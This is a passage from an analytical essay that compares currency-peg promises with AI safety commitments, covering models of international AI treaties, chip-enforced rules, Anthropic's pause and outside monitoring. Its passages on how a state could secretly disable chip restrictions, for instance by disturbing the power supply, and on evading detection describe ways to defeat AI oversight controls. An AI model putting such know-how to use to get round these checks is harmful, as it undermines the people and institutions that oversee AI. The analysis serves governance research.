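Aarne and Petrie admit that the model probably makes agreements look too stable in one respect. A government would surely rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed, but both outcomes have a value of zero in the model. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on q in their main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

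The leading country might also refuse to join. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if its rival's concessions raised the value of the agreement above 1.08.

The model also has multiple equilibria, like the pegs that speculators attacked in 1992. Suppose q is 70 per cent. If each state trusts the other, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and breaking it first is worth 0.95, so both keep it. If a state expects its rival to cheat, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning, worth about 0.41, while racing from the start gives it an even chance, worth about 0.68, so it races. The agreement then collapses only because the two states' expectations of each other have changed.

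### Why verification alone may hold better

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than rules locked into chips, provided it addressed the danger that led states to sign it. States could not easily break the locked rules, but under a verification-only agreement, a rival that discovers cheating can use its own unrestricted chips the same day. The cheat gains little by going first, so q stays near 50 per cent, and breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.68 in their main example.

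Under locked rules, a state might secretly find a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips. Its rival would still be bound after discovering this, and would need time to free its own chips. If the delay raised q to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08, making it better than complying. The cheating state could also refuse to sign any update that released its rival, so that the restrictions would bind only the state that had complied.

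Verification has a drawback, however. Every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, all of them can start dangerous training immediately. Fear of such a violent race may help keep the agreement in place, because a higher d makes cheating less attractive, but a higher d also makes a collapse more harmful. Argentina's dollar debts likewise discouraged it from abandoning its peg and made the peg's collapse more harmful.

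Locked rules would be better if breaking them for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, because a rival's response would then come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such a scenario especially plausible. Their preference for verification also depends on quick detection. If a secret data centre could run for a year before anyone noticed, the cheater would have a long head start under either arrangement. The other state must also be willing to respond, and it might hesitate if it doubted the evidence or feared the race more than the cheating.

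### What exists and what is only proposed

No country has signed a treaty like the one Finke describes, and in July 2026 he said efforts towards one were at a very early stage. The chip proposals are further along, because companies already want some of the same technology to protect their models from theft. By April 2025 some AI chips could encrypt data while working on it and confirm to an outsider what software they were running. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers had also built a prototype for testing a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. But the encryption did not yet work across several AI chips at once, as it would have to for any large training run.

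The parts that would make a promise hard to break still needed development: the tamper-proof case for AI chips, the separate guarantee processor, the automatic checking of complicated rules and the system of international signatures. Ordinary devices already use signed updates, but from a single manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outlined a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They thought deployment might take two to four years if engineers could add the equipment to existing chips. If manufacturers had to redesign the chips, it would take roughly four to eight years before the new ones replaced the old in advanced AI work.

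They wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still thought the technology might need several years. Petrie and colleagues had also hoped that American export rules issued in January 2025 would create demand by pushing companies to build secure chips for data centres abroad, but the next administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping those rules.

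Early versions would probably be easier to break than the full design. Petrie and Aarne explain that the methods existing chips use to reject unauthorised software can fail if an attacker disturbs the power supply at exactly the right moment. This might be acceptable for verification, because seals and inspections could reveal tampering afterwards. But a binding commitment needs a chip that stops working before its owner can get round the rule, which is much harder to build.

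## What separates the promises that held from those that broke

The main promises to keep a currency peg over the past two centuries differed in what conditions could release the promiser, who decided whether those conditions had been met, and who bore the losses if the promiser abandoned the peg.

| Promise | Trigger for leaving | Who judged it | Exit cost | Who bore it | What backed the promise | How it ended |
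|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gold, before 1797 | War, run on the Bank | Ministers | Dearer loans later | Taxpayers | Taxes, the Bank's reputation | Resumed 1821, old parity |
| US gold, before 1862 | Civil War | Congress | Dearer loans later | Taxpayers | Creditors' votes, later a set date | Resumed 1879, old parity |
| Limit on Bank of England notes, 1844 | Panic | Prime Minister and Chancellor | Answering to Parliament | Ministers | Gold for every note above the limit | Relaxed three times, then restored |
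| British gold, 1925 | None for a slump | Bank and ministers | Losses on sterling balances | Foreign holders of pounds | Thin reserves, foreign loans | Left 1931, no return |
| Britain in the ERM, 1990 | Realignment by consent | All members | Humiliation | The governing party | Borrowed reserves | Left 1992 |
| France in the ERM, 1979 | Realignment by consent | All members | Doubt about the single currency | The government | German support | Wider bands in 1993, then the euro |
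| Swiss cap, 2011 | None stated | The central bank | Dearer exports, lost trust | Exporters, brokers, the bank | Power to create francs | Abolished without warning, 2015 |
| Argentina, 1991 | None for a slump | Congress | Ruined debtors and banks | Borrowers and savers | Dollars, some government bonds | Collapsed 2001–02 |
| Hong Kong, 1983 | None | The government | Untested | Probably depositors | Large reserves and budget savings | Still in force |
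| Latvia, 2005 | Euro entry | EU members | Heavier euro debts | Borrowers | Loans of over 30% of output | Euro in 2014, same parity |
| Bulgaria, 1997 | Euro entry | EU members | Untested | Untested | Low public debt | Euro in 2026, same parity |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | The departing state | Russia dropped START II | Both countries | Matching limits | United States left, 2002 |
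| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Emergency, later rivals' conduct | Anthropic | Lost trust | Anthropic, people who relied on it | Its own published policy | Narrowed in 2026 |

The legal strength of a promise explains little about whether it held. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) ranks exchange-rate promises by how firmly they bind. A bare peg is the weakest. A peg is stronger if the government also promises not to print money to cover its deficit, and stronger still if the law requires foreign assets behind the currency. Argentina and Bulgaria both chose the legal version, but Argentina's peg broke and Bulgaria's held. Britain kept its promises to its lenders after 1797 with little more than taxes and a good reputation to back them.

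These are also the famous cases, and people remember them because they ended unusually well or badly. Economists have looked for patterns in larger samples.

### How long pegs last and how exits go

Most individual parities are short-lived. In *How to Exit From Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes?*, Aşıcı, Ivanova and Wyplosz (2005) cite Klein and Marion's 1997 finding that the median peg lasted ten months, and an estimate that pegged regimes in emerging markets last about eight years. The figures differ largely because a regime can survive many changes of parity. The ERM, for example, continued even though its members at first changed parities about once every eight or nine months.

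Aşıcı and colleagues, who published a later version of their study in 2008, examined 57 exits from pegs between 1975 and 2001. They counted any official or implicit commitment to keep a currency within limits as a peg. From six months before the exit to six months after, the median currency lost about 36 per cent of its value against the currency it had been pegged to. Output fell by a median of 4.6 per cent relative to trend between the year before the exit and the year after. In comparable periods without an exit, it rose slightly.

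Larger devaluations were only weakly correlated with deeper recessions (0.16, or 0.30 without Iraq in 1981, an extreme case). Economists such as Agénor (2004) call an exit from a peg orderly if the currency falls by no more than 25 per cent, but Aşıcı and colleagues found no natural dividing line between orderly and disorderly exits. Duttagupta, Fernandez and Karacadag (2005), in *Moving to a Flexible Exchange Rate*, count 139 moves to more flexible regimes between 1990 and 2002 and class a large share of them as crises.

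Countries that leave a peg differ from those that stay, which could distort any comparison of exits. Aşıcı and colleagues therefore first estimated what made a country leave, then used the result to correct their estimates of what happened afterward. The currency fell further if it had been overvalued or if reserves had already been shrinking. Output fell further the longer the country had kept its peg, as Aizenman and Glick also found. Capital controls made exits more likely but milder. Aşıcı and colleagues conclude that countries tend to wait too long to leave.

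*Exit Strategies*, a 1998 IMF study by Eichengreen, Ötker and colleagues, drew a similar lesson from case histories. As Aşıcı and colleagues summarise it, exits from a peg go better when the economy and the banks are sound and foreign money is flowing in.

Countries that left a peg during a boom kept stronger currencies, but their output then fell by nearly 0.9 points for each point it had been above trend. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because booms end. Sound budgets made no clear difference to how an exit went, which is surprising given what happened in Argentina and Bulgaria. But there was some evidence that a worsening budget made an exit more likely, so sound budgets may do more to prevent a forced exit than to soften one. The main estimates rest on only 46 exits, and several weakened when a peg was defined differently.

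In *Flexing Your Muscles*, Eichengreen and Rose (2011) studied 51 exits from strength, drawn from 119 departures from fixed rates since 1957. In each of the 51, the currency rose, or fell by less than 5 per cent, over the next three months. On average, growth, investment and exports barely changed after these exits, though growth tended to slow in countries that had been investing heavily and importing more each year. This is good evidence that leaving a peg need not hurt. But Eichengreen and Rose chose their cases partly by what the currency did afterwards, so they cannot show how often a government that hopes to leave from strength succeeds. Twenty of the 51 exits also came around 1971 to 1973, when the post-war system of dollar pegs broke down.

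A peg can leave a country unprepared for its end, because banks have little reason to learn how to trade currencies or insure against exchange rate changes while the peg lasts. Duttagupta and colleagues think an orderly exit needs an active currency market, a policy on when the central bank will intervene, a new public commitment to low inflation, and ways for firms and banks to manage currency risk. The government has to put these in place while the peg still works, when doing so may look like a plan to abandon it.

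### A trigger that outsiders can check

Bordo and Schwartz argued that an excuse for suspending gold convertibility had to be an event that people could recognise and that the authorities had not caused. Canzoneri's *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984) studies what happens when people cannot check the excuse. If the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve had planned, the Fed can say that it is only meeting higher demand for money, and its critics can say that it is creating inflation to raise employment. Canzoneri points out that nobody outside the Fed can settle the argument, because only the Fed knows its own forecast of the demand for money.

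*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) derives the best rule for a central bank that has information the public lacks. Without that private information, the bank would need no discretion, because a rule could prescribe a response to each situation. An escape clause with a public trigger is a rule of this kind. With private information, a clause that allows more inflation in a severe slump gives the bank a reason to call every slump severe. Society could penalise each such claim, for example by tightening the rule afterwards, but this would also penalise a bank that had told the truth. The paper shows that, under a technical condition on how likely large shocks are, a simple cap on inflation works better. The bank may choose any inflation rate up to the cap but may never exceed it.

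Their result is easy to apply to the model from the first section. Let slumps range evenly from −U (a boom) to U, and let only the government see them. If s is the share of years in which the best cap stops the government from inflating as much as it would like, then

s(1 + s) = 2k/U, and the cap is U(1 − s)/2

With U at 8, the best cap tightens as the standing temptation k grows:

| Temptation k | Inflation cap | Share of years in which it binds |
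|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 72% |
| 8 | 0 | All |

Once the temptation is as large as the worst shock, the government should have no discretion. Flood and Isard found the same limit for their mixtures of rule and discretion. When the temptation is smaller, the government should have some freedom, but less than it would ask for. Athey and colleagues add that the cap should generally vary with anything the public can observe. A promise can therefore have wide exceptions for events everyone can see, such as a war, and narrow ones for claims only the promiser can check.

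The monetary cases only partly fit this. Britain suspended convertibility in 1797 and the United States did so in 1862, both during wars that anyone could see, and both later restored it. Britain left gold again in 1931, during an equally visible slump, and did not return. Hong Kong's peg has held without any trigger for suspending it. A trigger that outsiders can check seems to help a government suspend a promise without losing trust, but it does not ensure that the government will keep the promise or restore it.

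AI promises do badly on this test. The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about it, and METR formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were not public. A cap would help only if it applied to something outsiders can measure, as they can with inflation. The computing power used in a training run comes closer to this than a judgement about whether a model is safe. The theory also assumes that each year's shock is unrelated to the last, whereas AI capabilities accumulate.

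A company can also help trigger its own escape clause. If Anthropic released a stronger model and a rival cut corners to catch up, the rival's conduct might have satisfied the 2024 competitor clause. People may reasonably wonder whether a developer that cites a race has been speeding it up.

### A believable return

Lenders expect a government to return to an old promise only if somebody still wants it after living without it. They could see why Britain and the United States would go back to gold, because people with political power wanted the old parity. After 1931 that wish faded once ministers found that being off gold was better than they had feared.

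A country can sometimes replace a promise with a different one instead of returning to it. Bulgaria replaced its currency board with the euro, and Britain replaced its peg with an inflation target in 1992. This is why Duttagupta and colleagues put a new commitment to low inflation on their list. People seem to need to know which rule comes next. Argentina could not tell them in December 2001, and the peso collapsed.

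Anthropic's escape clauses did not provide for a return, but it published a replacement for the general pause the same day it dropped it. That resembles Britain's move to an inflation target more than Argentina's rushed search for a replacement. But official statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, while Anthropic reports on its own progress and can revise the goals.

### Means to bear the adjustment

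The parities that survived a severe crisis had large resources behind them. Hong Kong had reserves and budget savings, the franc had German support, and Latvia had foreign loans. Britain in 1931 and 1992 was defending the pound with borrowed money, and by late 2001 Argentina could not borrow at all. The Swiss cap is an exception, because the central bank could have kept creating francs indefinitely but chose to stop.

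Resources gave governments more time to adjust but did not make the adjustment painless. According to the IMF, Hong Kong's output fell by more than 5 per cent in 1998, and unemployment rose from 2.2 per cent in 1997 to 6.3 per cent in 1999. A government needs enough money to defend the peg and enough support at home to survive a recession. Countries with both may also have been least likely to need a hard peg, so the pattern does not show that resources alone would have saved the others.

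An AI developer's lead over its rivals is the nearest thing it has to a reserve. A company that needs four months to build safeguards can pause and still be ahead if it leads by six months, but it will finish the pause behind if it leads by only two. Like reserves, a lead shrinks when the company uses it. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead follows this logic, but the promise therefore lapses when a delay could put the company behind.

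### Exit costs that fall on the promiser

Peel's handling of the limit on bank notes came close to Obstfeld's ideal of a penalty that hurts only the policymaker. In 1992 the damage to the Conservative Party far exceeded the damage to the country. In Argentina, the penalty fell on the wider economy. De la Torre and colleagues describe the country's peg as a "master contract" on which other contracts depended, so breaking it also broke the contracts for loans, deposits and utility tariffs. They see a contradiction between making a peg harder to leave and wanting a smooth exit.

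Who bears the cost of exit predicts how much an exit harms the public, but it is a poor predictor of whether a promise lasts. The ruinous cost of exit kept Argentina's peg in place for years, while Britain's government gave up defending its peg within a day.

Penalties for officials encourage delay. Blomberg, Frieden and Stein (2005), in *Sustaining Fixed Rates*, found that fixed exchange rates in Latin America from 1960 to 1999 were more likely to survive as an election approached. Governments presumably put off devaluing until after the vote. Penalties may also lead ministers to gamble on saving the promise, as in Argentina in 2001. Personal penalties therefore work better when someone other than the official who faces them decides whether the trigger has occurred.

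Athey and colleagues cite the economist Carl Walsh's theoretical result that a suitable pay contract would remove the inflation bias if central bankers cared about their own wages, but they note that such contracts are "at best, rarely used". An AI developer could similarly deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. But Patell and Guest warn that sums that look very large today might seem trivial if powerful AI brought enormous economic growth.

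A dozen hand-picked cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. But having the means to bear the adjustment distinguishes the pegs that survived from those that were abandoned more clearly than anything else in the table. Anthropic's general pause commitment had no trigger that outsiders could check, no stated return and no secure lead, so it is not surprising that it did not last long.

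### Runs and races

When holders of a currency doubt its peg, they rush to sell within hours. Rivals that doubt an AI company's promise to pause have nothing to sell. They can speed up their own work, but that takes months. The company can therefore openly discuss leaving the commitment, publish the conditions for doing so and give notice, which is a reason to prefer flexible terms.

A race can start as soon as one state gives notice that it is leaving an AI treaty, and an easy exit clause may lead the other states to prepare for one from the start. Flexible terms are safer when the notice period is longer than the time other states need to respond, and when everyone can see whether the departing state is keeping the rules until it leaves.

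### No daily price for an AI promise

Markets price the risk of devaluation every day through interest rates and forward rates. In 1996 and 1997, Argentina could have seen from these rates that it had a calm moment to leave its peg. The rates can be wrong, as they were about the pound in 1992, but a government can at least watch them.

Nobody has to risk money on whether Anthropic will delay a model. Researchers, employees and legislators form opinions, and METR reviews particular reports, but there is no equivalent of an interest rate that rises when confidence falls. This protects an AI developer from the kind of attack in which higher interest rates make a government more likely to break its promise. But the developer also avoids the daily penalty that a government pays in higher rates for hinting that it might abandon its peg, so it can weaken its promise through several small revisions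 before most people notice.

AI promises have no market price, which is a reason to give them firmer terms, or at least regular outside inspection. A flexible promise needs someone to notice when the promiser is using too much of its freedom. Bond traders did this for the gold standard without being asked, but an AI promise needs inspectors who can see the company's private evidence.

### Harm that nobody can undo

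Britain and Argentina recovered after leaving their pegs. An AI catastrophe, however, could be permanent, and nobody can take back a dangerous model once thieves or the public have copies.

The first section's model shows how much this matters. Allowing the government to leave in slumps reduced the average yearly loss from 5.00 to 4.41, a gain of 0.59, and the government used the clause one year in ten. Now suppose each use brings a probability r of a permanent loss worth 1,000, or two centuries of ordinary losses under the rule. The clause is worth having only if

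0.1 × r × 1,000 < 0.59, which is to say if r is below about 0.6 per cent

Even a very small risk of irreversible harm can outweigh the everyday benefits of an escape clause. This is a strong reason for rigid commitments against particular actions, such as releasing the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

The same calculation favours flexibility when obeying the rule risks the permanent loss. A state might need forbidden computing power to defend itself against a rogue AI system, and the rule would then cause the damage if the state's chips could not run. Keeping a pause too long also harms people, such as patients who die before AI helps to find a cure. But a government can lift a pause at any time and cannot undo a release, so waiting usually leaves it more choices when it is unsure which error it is making.

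### Restraint that depends on others

A country can peg its currency alone, and Bulgaria's low inflation did not depend on Argentina keeping its peg. But much of the benefit of pausing AI development depends on what others do, as Karnofsky argued. This favours AI commitments that release a party when others break theirs.

Some restraints are useful even if competitors don't adopt them. Protecting a model from theft and blocking dangerous requests, for example, reduce the harm that model can do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections unconditional for roughly this reason. An exception that lets a developer drop a commitment because of rivals' conduct works only if everyone can tell what those rivals have done.

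States might also doubt one another's future leaders. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A government that sincerely promises restraint may lose power, or may change its mind once it could dominate its rivals. However, if a rival is unsure whether AI could ever give one country such an advantage, a modest increase in trust might be enough to keep the peace, and that trust might need to last only until the rival had caught up.

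### The best case for rigid terms

An AI developer close to building a powerful model faces a strong temptation to continue, and only the developer can see much of the evidence. Athey and colleagues recommend little or no discretion in that situation. Any escape clause broad enough to cover unforeseen events will also cover ordinary competition, as Anthropic's did by its second version. The people who made the promise may be gone by the time it matters, and the first serious breach may leave no chance to recover. If the rule turns out to be too strict, people lose some years of benefits, but they can estimate and survive that loss.

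The case for rigid AI commitments is strongest for a few measurable, irreversible actions. It is weaker for binding a whole industry to today's idea of what is dangerous. That idea may become outdated, just as Argentina's currency peg suited the hyperinflation of 1991 very well but the recession of 1999 very badly.

### The best case for flexible terms

Nobody yet knows how to write the right rule. Tests that seemed reliable have failed within days, and Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous when its models reached them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers even when AI agents, rather than governments, make them, and it suggests limiting the power to commit. A promiser that expects ruin from admitting that a threshold has been crossed will demand proof that no one can provide. The exits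 from pegs suggest that keeping an unsuitable promise usually makes its end worse, and that revising it calmly and early does much less harm.

However, studies of exits measure only what happened to the country that left. An AI developer could do well after abandoning a commitment while everyone else bears the added risk. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a wise early revision from an opportunistic one, because both happen before the promise becomes burdensome.
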